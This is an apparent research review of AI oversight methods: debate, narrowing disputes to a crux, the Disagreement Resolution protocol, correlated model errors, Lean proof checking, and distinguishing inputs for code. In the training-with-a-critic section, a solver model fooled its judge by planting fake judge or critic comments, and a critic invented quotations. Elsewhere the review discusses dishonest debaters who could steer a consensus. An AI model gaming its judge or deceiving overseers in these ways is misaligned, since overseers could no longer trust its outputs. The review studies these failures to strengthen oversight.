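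Dai and colleagues also tested whether cruxes improve forecasts. They gave three smaller models a crux and its answer, then asked for the probability of the main event. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped less, although their market score was nearly as high. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about whether somebody would announce a plan rather than whether they would carry it out. Announcements can move a market without being strong evidence of what will finally happen, so an overseer who picks cruxes by how much they change people's minds could check the wrong thing.

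## Does narrowing help a weaker judge reach the right answer?

An overseer needs the judge to reach the right answer, and a crux can move a betting market without making that more likely. A direct test would use questions that a weak judge can't answer alone and on which two stronger models disagree. It would compare the judge's accuracy after ruling on one narrowed point with its accuracy after reading both full arguments. The experiments so far come close to this test, but none matches it exactly.

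Earlier work tested debate without narrowing. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Consultants who may change sides

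Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing narrowing. In their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, two models called consultants look for the crux together, as in double crux, and either may change its answer:

1. Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question and explains its reasoning.
2. If the answers differ, each consultant reads the other's reasoning, lists every conflict it finds, and says who has the stronger case on each.
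3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The consultants repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the result and picks an answer. It may reject an answer on which the consultants agree.

One example is a puzzle about making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The models had to choose the correct intermediate result from five options. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but its calculation was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7 and never produces a 6. After reading each other's reasoning, the models swapped answers, then swapped back. In the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, noting that the other calculation used only three of the numbers.

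The crux is whether a solution must use all four numbers, which anyone can settle by reading the question. The judge never had to settle it, because the consultants had already agreed.

Jiang and colleagues took very hard questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of models as consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept the 620 cases in which the two consultants in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In another condition, the judge read arguments that the consultants had written without seeing each other's.

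| Basis for the answer | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge with two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge with a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge with Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored about 50%.

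Always trusting the better consultant, without any discussion or judge, would have scored slightly higher than Disagreement Resolution. Disagreement Resolution beat the better consultant in only five of the 12 combinations, four of them on GPQA. An overseer may not know which consultant is better, but could find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that removes this shortcut by dropping questions until each consultant was right about half the time, so that trusting either one would score about 50%. Averaged over consultants and judges, Disagreement Resolution then scored 71% on GPQA and 62% on SuperGPQA, so the discussion helped on those sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, it scored 43%, which is worse than choosing at random.

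### What was left for the judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the consultants reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed runs, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. Only 12 runs left the judge a dispute to settle, and in those it had to choose one of the original answers rather than rule on a crux. The experiment therefore shows how well these consultants correct each other, but it provides very little evidence about whether a weak judge can settle a narrowed question.

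At least 215 of the consultants' 607 agreements, or 35%, were on a wrong answer, and each time one consultant had started with the right answer and given it up. This minimum follows from the published accuracies, which imply that the judge was wrong in 229 of the 619 runs. At most 14 of those errors can have come from unsettled disputes or from the judge rejecting a consensus.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right on 56 of 88 questions. After Claude had talked to GPT-4o, the judge was right on 34.

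Jiang and colleagues report how often each consultant kept or changed a right or wrong answer. From their figures, one can work out how likely a consultant was to switch in any one turn:

| Consultant | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o was as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so the judge couldn't infer from a switch which answer was right. Kimi was much more likely to switch when it was wrong, which helps explain why its pair did better.

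The consultants' stated confidence did not help much either. Jiang and colleagues convert low, medium and high confidence to probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, and measure the squared error. The error was about 0.1 when a consultant ended a turn with the right answer and about 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one. They conclude that the consultants were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth or stayed with it. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so these figures mostly show that the consultants were confident either way.

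Jiang and colleagues prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate for a weak enough judge if the consultants are well calibrated. Their proof guarantees a chance of agreement on the truth of at least $1 - 8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the squared error. But on their three-level scale, $\beta$ is at least 0.0625, so the guaranteed chance is at most 50%, which weakens the theoretical case for Disagreement Resolution.

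Prompting one of the consultants to resist agreement made almost no difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 85 of 126 GPQA answers were right without the prompt, and 84 or 86 were right with it, depending on which consultant received it.

The benefit over debate also depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers ranked three judges on each question set by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. A better judge can learn from an open dispute but gains little from a consensus it would accept anyway. The third judge was GPT-4, a 2023 model, so even the stronger judges were weak by current standards.

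Finally, the protocol assumes that consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. This seems too favorable to their protocol, because a dishonest model only has to persuade the other consultant, and the judge will then almost always follow, whereas in a debate an honest model can keep objecting in front of the judge.

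### People and models as judges of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known technologies. One pair is about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

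The study had 507 non-expert human participants in five conditions. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose a statement and later chose again.

Among people who read a debate alone, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These percentages would fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before and 53 after, which is small enough that the size of the effect is uncertain. When a single model argued for one statement and answered questions about it, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance.

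People were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgements made after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could accept the confident judgements and check the rest more thoroughly, although about one in four of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

Results for AI judges varied. These are the figures for models that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief:

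| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that improved by a statistically significant amount, and Gemma got significantly worse. But these results aren't directly comparable with those for people, because the models had probably seen many of these facts in training and so had less room to improve. All except Gemma still finished well above the human judges. When the researchers instructed models to start from a belief that was false in half the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. A better comparison would use questions whose answers neither people nor models already know.

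The debaters argued about the whole statement the judge had to decide and did not narrow the dispute to a single crux. The study is evidence that reading a dispute can help people, but it doesn't show whether focusing on a single crux would have helped them more.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using votes from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. A solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the vote, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model learned both roles.

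Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's votes stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse.

The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

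But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited each attack to 50 to 150 words. They also tried a weaker judge that could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge.

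This experiment didn't narrow the dispute either, because the judge still had to decide whether the final answer was right, even when the critic pointed to one bad line. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that notices the error may then have to solve the problem itself. To narrow the dispute, a protocol would have to ask the judge about the disputed line and specify in advance what follows from its verdict.

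They also tried having the solver write numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell rapidly, so dividing the work into steps was not enough to protect the judge.

### Two ways to reach a false consensus

In Disagreement Resolution, false consensus arose when a consultant gave up a right answer. Two models can also start with the same wrong answer, which leaves no dispute to narrow.

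Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For 349 open models on a different set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

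Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

Tieman and Markou's measure gives lower scores than Kim and colleagues' measure because it counts every case where at least one model is wrong, while Kim and colleagues count only cases where both are wrong.

In an invented example of what a 60% rate would mean for an overseer, two models are each right on 80% of questions and both wrong on 12%.

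| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 16% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 7.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4.8% |

The models disagree on 20.8% of the questions. A judge who always picked the right answer when either model had it would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. But in nearly a quarter of the disputes, neither model is right. Jiang and colleagues left such cases out of their experiment, so a working system would probably do worse than their figures suggest. The models also agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of the questions, about one in eleven of those they agree on, and these errors would pass without a dispute.

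Confidence doesn't reliably reveal errors that models share. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to give it in most of its samples. The answer key may have been wrong for some of these questions.

Adding models and taking a vote may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

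A judge that shares the consultants' mistakes won't catch them. Kim and colleagues had judge models grade other models' answers by comparing them with the judge's own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

Discussion can then spread an error to models that didn't start with it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) covers groups of three models in which two initially agreed and the third did not. When these groups became unanimous, they usually settled on the original majority's answer, and doing so was also the most common way they reached a unanimous wrong answer. The human-judges study found a similar pattern in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. When a panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority switched 53.8% of the time and judges in the majority 5.1%. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy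 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

In that study, seven-judge panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of identical models did not improve. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the different models may not fully explain the improvement.

Models don't always adopt the majority's wrong answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates answer changes caused by other models from those a model makes when it reconsiders on its own. When at least one other model had the right answer, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. This is consistent with the gains Jiang and colleagues found on GPQA.

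A model that gives in may also still hold the information behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted companions all gave the same wrong answer to questions that depend on an unstated linking fact. The researchers read the models' internal activity and found that, in all four models, copies that had given in often still represented the original linking fact. Whether a model could see its own earlier answer also affected how often it gave in. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it.

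An overseer should therefore keep the consultants' first answers and treat any consensus reached after a consultant changes its answer as unverified. The judge could check the conflict that led to the change, as well as whether the final answer looks sound. In the puzzle, the judge would check whether the sum uses all four numbers. The consultants in Disagreement Resolution already write down these conflicts, but nobody has tested whether judging them would prevent false consensus.

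### How small judging errors add up

A judge will sometimes get even a well-narrowed question wrong. These mistakes matter most in protocols that repeat a debate many times. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, the protocol of Li and colleagues exposes a false claim in at least 1 of 64 runs on average, but an honest debater is certain to win only if the judge never makes a mistake.

The following figures are a worked calculation, not experimental results. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, and its errors are independent. The chance that an honest debater fails at least once in 64 runs is

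$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%.$$

Exposing a false claim with 95% certainty takes 191 runs, and an honest debater would fail at least one of them about 85% of the time. If a single rejection lost the debate, most honest debaters would therefore lose.

Counting rejections over more runs would help, because a dishonest debater should collect more of them. Suppose the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves. In the worst case for the overseer, a dishonest debater has to defend a false leaf in exactly 1 of 64 runs and a true leaf in the rest. The judge then rejects a leaf in this share of runs:

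$$\tfrac{1}{64} \times 0.99 + \tfrac{63}{64} \times 0.01 \approx 2.5\%.$$

| | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejection per run | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Expected rejections in 64 runs | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected rejections in 1,000 runs | 10 | 25 |

After 64 runs, honest and dishonest debaters are hard to tell apart. After 1,000 runs, an overseer could reject any debater who was rejected in 17 or more of them. This rule would reject an honest debater about 3% of the time and accept a dishonest one about 3% of the time. If the judge made both kinds of error 5% of the time, the same reliability would take nearly 4,000 runs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also uses repetition in its protocol for judges who answer inconsistently, averaging many independent judgements of a disputed step.

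Counting works only if the overseer knows the judge's error rate, which requires testing the judge on leaves with known answers. Counting also fails if the errors aren't random. A dishonest debater who knows which false claims the judge tends to believe can build an argument from them, and more runs won't expose it.

Having a second judge recheck each rejected leaf would take much less work than running 1,000 debates. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first, their errors are independent, and a debater loses only if both reject the same leaf. Over 191 runs, an honest debater would have about a 2% chance of losing, and the overseer would still have about a 95% chance of catching a dishonest one. The second judge would check only about two leaves for an honest debater and five for a dishonest one.

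But the two judges' errors have to be independent. If the second judge repeated 60% of the first judge's wrongful rejections, an honest debater would lose about 68% of the time. A tool that fails for different reasons would therefore be a better second judge than another language model.

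## Can proof checkers and tests settle disputes over mathematics and code?

Mathematics and programming both have checking tools that fail for different reasons than language models do. In mathematics, the tool is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Many AI researchers use one called Lean. The user states a theorem formally and supplies a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows. The user can skip a step with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean reports it, so anyone can see whether a proof is complete.

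To settle a dispute over one informal step, somebody has to turn that step into a formal statement. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model's solution to a problem about a quadratic function goes from the equations $12a-2b=20$ and $9a+b=14$ to $a=4/3$. The formal version of this step is "if these equations hold, then $a=4/3$". Failing to find a proof of this doesn't show that it is false, so a critic has to prove the opposite, "if these equations hold, then $a$ is not $4/3$". Lean accepted a proof of that statement.

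Two models that disagree about a step could settle it by having one try to prove the step and the other try to prove its negation. The proof checker Lean can't accept both proofs unless the assumptions contradict each other. If neither model finds a proof, the dispute stays open.

Wang and colleagues also explain the example in ordinary prose, where they give the correct value as $4/5$, which is wrong too. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives $30a=48$, so $a=8/5$. The formal proof is still sound, but it establishes only that $a$ isn't $4/3$ and doesn't support the value given in the prose.

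### A correct proof of something else

Lean checks only the formal statement, so the two sides can still disagree about whether it matches the informal one. Suppose a solution goes from $x^2=4$ to $x=2$, and an earlier step established that $x$ is positive. If the translator leaves that fact out, Lean will accept a proof that the step is invalid, since $x$ could be −2. If nothing establishes that $x$ is positive but the translator assumes it, Lean will accept a proof of a faulty step. Language models often do this translation, and Wang and colleagues warn of both mistakes, along with reversed implications and weakened conclusions.

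Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, Lean may not have checked the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the theorem that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. They wrote a proof with a wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x=0$ this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked a version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write their argument in Lean. The model used the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so its Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was wrong.

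Lean can't detect when a formal proof argues differently from the written one, because it treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) sets stricter conditions for proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. Each formal step has to match a sentence of the written proof, in the same order, and rely only on the assumptions that the sentence uses. A script can check the order, but human experts have to judge whether each step means the same as its sentence.

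An overseer doesn't always need to narrow a disagreement to one point. If two models disagree about whether a theorem is true, any valid formal proof settles it, as long as the formal statement matches the theorem. The overseer only has to read that statement and its definitions. Quartz (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript with solutions to ten old problems, along with Lean proofs that contain no placeholders. A reader who only wants to know whether the ten theorems hold can skip most of those pages. But if the models disagree about whether a particular written proof works, somebody has to check its steps.

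### FaithSieve

Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve to find the first erroneous step in a written proof. They don't give Lean the whole theorem, because an automatic prover can bypass the error. If a proof goes from $a$ to $b$ and then from $b$ to $c$, a formal proof that $a$ implies $c$ doesn't show that either step is right. The system works as follows:

1. A language model splits each step into smaller ones without repairing anything, and records what the proof has established and what it still has to show after each.
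2. The model rates how suspicious each small step is. On average, the system selects about five of the 16 small steps in a proof for closer examination.
3. The model writes out what each selected step has to establish, for instance that two cases cover every possibility.
4. A calculator program handles plain arithmetic. For everything else, the model writes a Lean statement, and a checker, also a language model, scores how faithful it is. A low score sends the statement back for revision.
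5. If the step looks right, the model tries to prove it in Lean, for up to ten minutes. If it looks wrong, the model tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence of an error. If there is none, the model makes a judgement from all the evidence.

The score in step 4 is

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}},$$

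where each part runs from 0 to 1. A translation that keeps the conclusion but only half the assumptions scores about 0.71 if its overall score is 1. Some faults, such as proving the converse, rule a statement out whatever its total. If a statement never passes this check, or the proof search runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive and not as evidence of an error.

The team tested the system on proofs GPT-4o wrote, in which doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error. The table shows how often each method named the right step or correctly found no error.

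| Method | 350 olympiad problems | 200 university problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B reads the proof | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| FaithSieve with Qwen3.5-9B | 74.0% | 69.5% |

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve raised fewer false alarms and located errors more accurately than the model alone, but it didn't catch more flawed proofs. False alarms fell from 33 to 14 among the 153 sound olympiad proofs. The published figures imply that each method caught 189 flawed olympiad proofs, and that GPT-5.4 alone correctly identified the faulty step in 133 of them and FaithSieve in 146. Each missed eight of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs, and on the university problems FaithSieve missed six of 70, compared with four for GPT-5.4 alone. An overseer whose main worry is accepting a flawed proof would therefore gain little.

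When the team loosened the translation check, accuracy with GPT-5.4 on the olympiad problems fell to 70.9%, slightly below what the model scored by just reading the proofs. Yet the check is weak. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the check had accepted. Some of these were trivially true, and others were weaker than the original or had extra assumptions. Of the statements the check accepted, 89% were faithful, compared with 85% of all the statements reviewed. It isn't clear why loosening such a weak check lowered accuracy so much. The sample is small, but a person should still compare the formal statement with the original before relying on Lean's verdict.

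FaithSieve also takes a lot of computation. With GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a single reading. Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary judgement would work as well with a similar number of tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B and 200 examples from an older collection of reasoning errors. FaithSieve scored 61.0%, while a majority vote of 241 readings, which used about as many tokens, scored 51.0%. A procedure in which the model attacked, defended and judged suspected errors without Lean scored 55.5% with 83% as many tokens as FaithSieve.

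### The abc dispute

These proofs are short exercises that an expert could check in an afternoon. Number theorists have argued since 2012 about a proof that almost nobody can check, even though they narrowed the dispute to one step years ago.

The proof concerns the abc conjecture, which is about sums $a+b=c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The conjecture compares $c$ with $r$, the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For $3+125=128$, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $r$ is 30, much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any $\varepsilon>0$, only finitely many sums have $c > r^{1+\varepsilon}$.

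In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Other specialists struggled even to say what they would have to check. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto for several days of discussion with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi, and then reported a serious gap in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. The corollary implies the abc conjecture, as the mathematics wiki nLab explains.

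Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had conflated objects that his theory keeps distinct. A journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, and neither side changed its mind. Mochizuki's proof needs many distinct versions of a certain structure. In his *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi takes a third position, arguing that Mochizuki never properly established that these versions exist and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't.

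The mathematicians had found the disputed point, and the proof depends on it. But checking it requires mastering hundreds of pages of definitions and arguments, and the two sides disagree about what the objects in the corollary are. So they had no test whose result both sides had agreed to accept.

A group called Project LANA (2026) is trying to supply one by formalising the disputed passage in Lean. Its core members include Hoshi and several mathematicians with experience of Lean. By its own account, the group spent 2025 turning the controversy into statements precise enough to formalise. At a meeting in San Diego in February 2026, it reduced the problem to whether a certain diagram commutes, meaning that two routes through a series of constructions give the same result. The theory allows three kinds of indeterminacy along the way, so part of the problem is what "the same" should mean. The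 group believes Mochizuki's papers don't fully prove that the diagram commutes. Its concern is similar, but not identical, to that of Scholze and Stix.

Adam Topaz, a member of the group, then wrote a Lean skeleton of the argument up to the disputed point. Mochizuki's side drafted code to fill the gap. The draft still contains many black boxes, parts that the code assumes without proof. Lean will accept a proof that assumes the disputed point, so code that runs without errors doesn't yet settle the dispute. Mochizuki's progress report *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication. By its interim report of July 2026, Project LANA had not reconstructed a proof of the missing step, and it gave no verdict on the theory.

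A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, because its statement takes only a few lines of Lean and any number theorist could check the translation. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could object that the team had mistranslated his objects, much as he objected to Scholze and Stix.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Leading experts have spent years on the abc dispute, but AI models now produce proofs much faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

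OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A sign error is a very narrow point for an overseer to check, but someone has to find it first. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

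Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 have none. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of these, a guess that is probably low for research mathematics, the total would be 8,640 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. The results also cover too many fields for one person to check them all. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

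What a reader has to do depends on the question:

| Question | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | Check that the formal statement matches the theorem | Read the whole proof, or formalise it |
| Is the written proof right? | Compare the two proofs step by step | Read the whole proof |
| Is the result new and important? | Ask a specialist | Ask a specialist |

OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, which may not take long. Its model took about 88 hours to find an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

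The same proof shows why the Lean code needs to be compared with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found that the code doesn't follow the paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives of the input up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Another bound differs in both its content and its proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem can therefore be true while the paper's own argument remains unchecked.

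Models may be able to help with the comparison. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to describe the mismatch in the lemma, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma worried them.

On October 26, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders cannot dispute specific steps until the committee releases the proof.

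### Two programs that disagree

Programs are easier to compare than proofs because anyone can run them. If two models write different programs for the same task, an overseer can look for a distinguishing input, which is one that makes the programs give different outputs. For example, if the task is to round prices to the nearest whole euro, €2.50 is a distinguishing input when one program rounds it to €2 and the other to €3.

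| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | **3** | **2** |
| 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

Program A rounds halves up, like JavaScript's standard rounding function, and program B rounds them to the nearest even number, like Python's. Replaying the programs, as in refereed delegation, would only confirm that each ran correctly. The judge has to decide whether 2.5 should become 3 or 2, and an accountant who can't read code could answer that.

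The choice of rounding rule can change a total. The prices 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 add up to 8. Program A rounds them to 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, while program B rounds them to 0, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. A shop may still have to use program A's rule if its contracts or the tax rules require it.

Finding an input that distinguishes the two programs takes some care. Both give 4 for 3.5, even though they treat halves differently. Among the 10,000 prices from 0.00 to 99.99, they give different results for only 50. Someone testing prices at random would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one of these, but a computer can try all 10,000. For programs that accept arbitrary text or long lists, nobody can try every input, so agreement on a million inputs doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent.

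A language model can suggest inputs instead. In *Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025), Dacheng Li, Cao and colleagues have a model write inputs that are likely to make two candidate programs produce different outputs. A computer runs both programs, and the model chooses between them after seeing the outputs. A model that has misunderstood the task can still prefer the wrong output. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury and colleagues leave the decision to a programmer. Their system shows the programmer an example of what the code might do and asks whether it is what they want. In a study with 15 programmers, this helped participants judge AI-written code more accurately.

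Proof assistants can check programs too, but someone still has to say exactly what the program should do. Suppose the formal requirement is that the output be a whole number no more than 0.5 from the input. Both 2 and 3 satisfy this for an input of 2.5, so Lean could accept proofs that both programs are correct. As with the translated proofs, the dispute would then be about what the person who set the task meant.

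### What tests miss

Some security holes show up only on inputs that an ordinary tester wouldn't try. Two programs that look up customers by name might give identical results for thousands of names. But if one pastes the name straight into a database command, an attacker can type text that the database treats as an instruction and read everyone's records. That text is a distinguishing input, but someone has to think of it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that coding agents often produced features that worked but were insecure.

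Other differences never appear in the output. One program might write passwords to a log file. It might also take slightly longer to reject a password whose first letters are right, which lets an attacker work out the correct password letter by letter. A tester can catch these problems only by recording what the program stores and how long it takes.

Maintainability is harder still, because it depends on changes that nobody has made yet. A program that repeats the same rounding rule in 40 places can give the right answer to every input today, so no current test reveals that a programmer will have to find all 40 when the rule changes. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found in 2025 that agents often wrote working code that wasn't fit to merge into a project, for reasons such as missing tests and poor general quality. If two models disagree about which of two working programs will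 be easier to maintain, someone who knows the project has to read the code.

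## In which domains can a costly disagreement be narrowed?

Proof checkers and test runs let an overseer check one step in mathematics or code with little effort. Most other fields have no such tool, and checking the final narrowed point may take years or may not be possible. The next table compares nine domains. "Measured" means an experiment, survey or case study supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry is based on how people in the field usually work, and it could be wrong.

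| Domain | Comparing intermediate results | Leaf check and its cost | How far one point decides the answer | Kind of dispute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic computation | Exact, by hash | Run one step; in Verde, about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model | Fully: one false step refutes a run | Fact | Measured |
| Formal mathematics | Exact, once both sides accept the translation | Up to ten minutes of proof search per step, plus a person's comparison with the original | Fully: every step must hold | Fact, or definition if the translation is in doubt | Measured on exercises, inferred for research |
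| Code | Easy for outputs, hard for internal steps | Run both programs on one input (seconds) and ask someone which output is right (minutes) | Fully for a wrong output, less for maintainability | Fact, or definition of the task | Benefit to programmers measured in a small study, costs inferred |
| Factual questions over documents | Possible after a model extracts the claims | Read a passage (minutes) | Strongly if the answer links several facts | Fact | Accuracy measured, costs inferred |
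| Medical diagnosis | Easy for test results, harder for overall judgements | A test or a specialist's opinion (minutes to weeks) | Varies with the illness | Mostly fact | Search for planted errors measured, the rest inferred |
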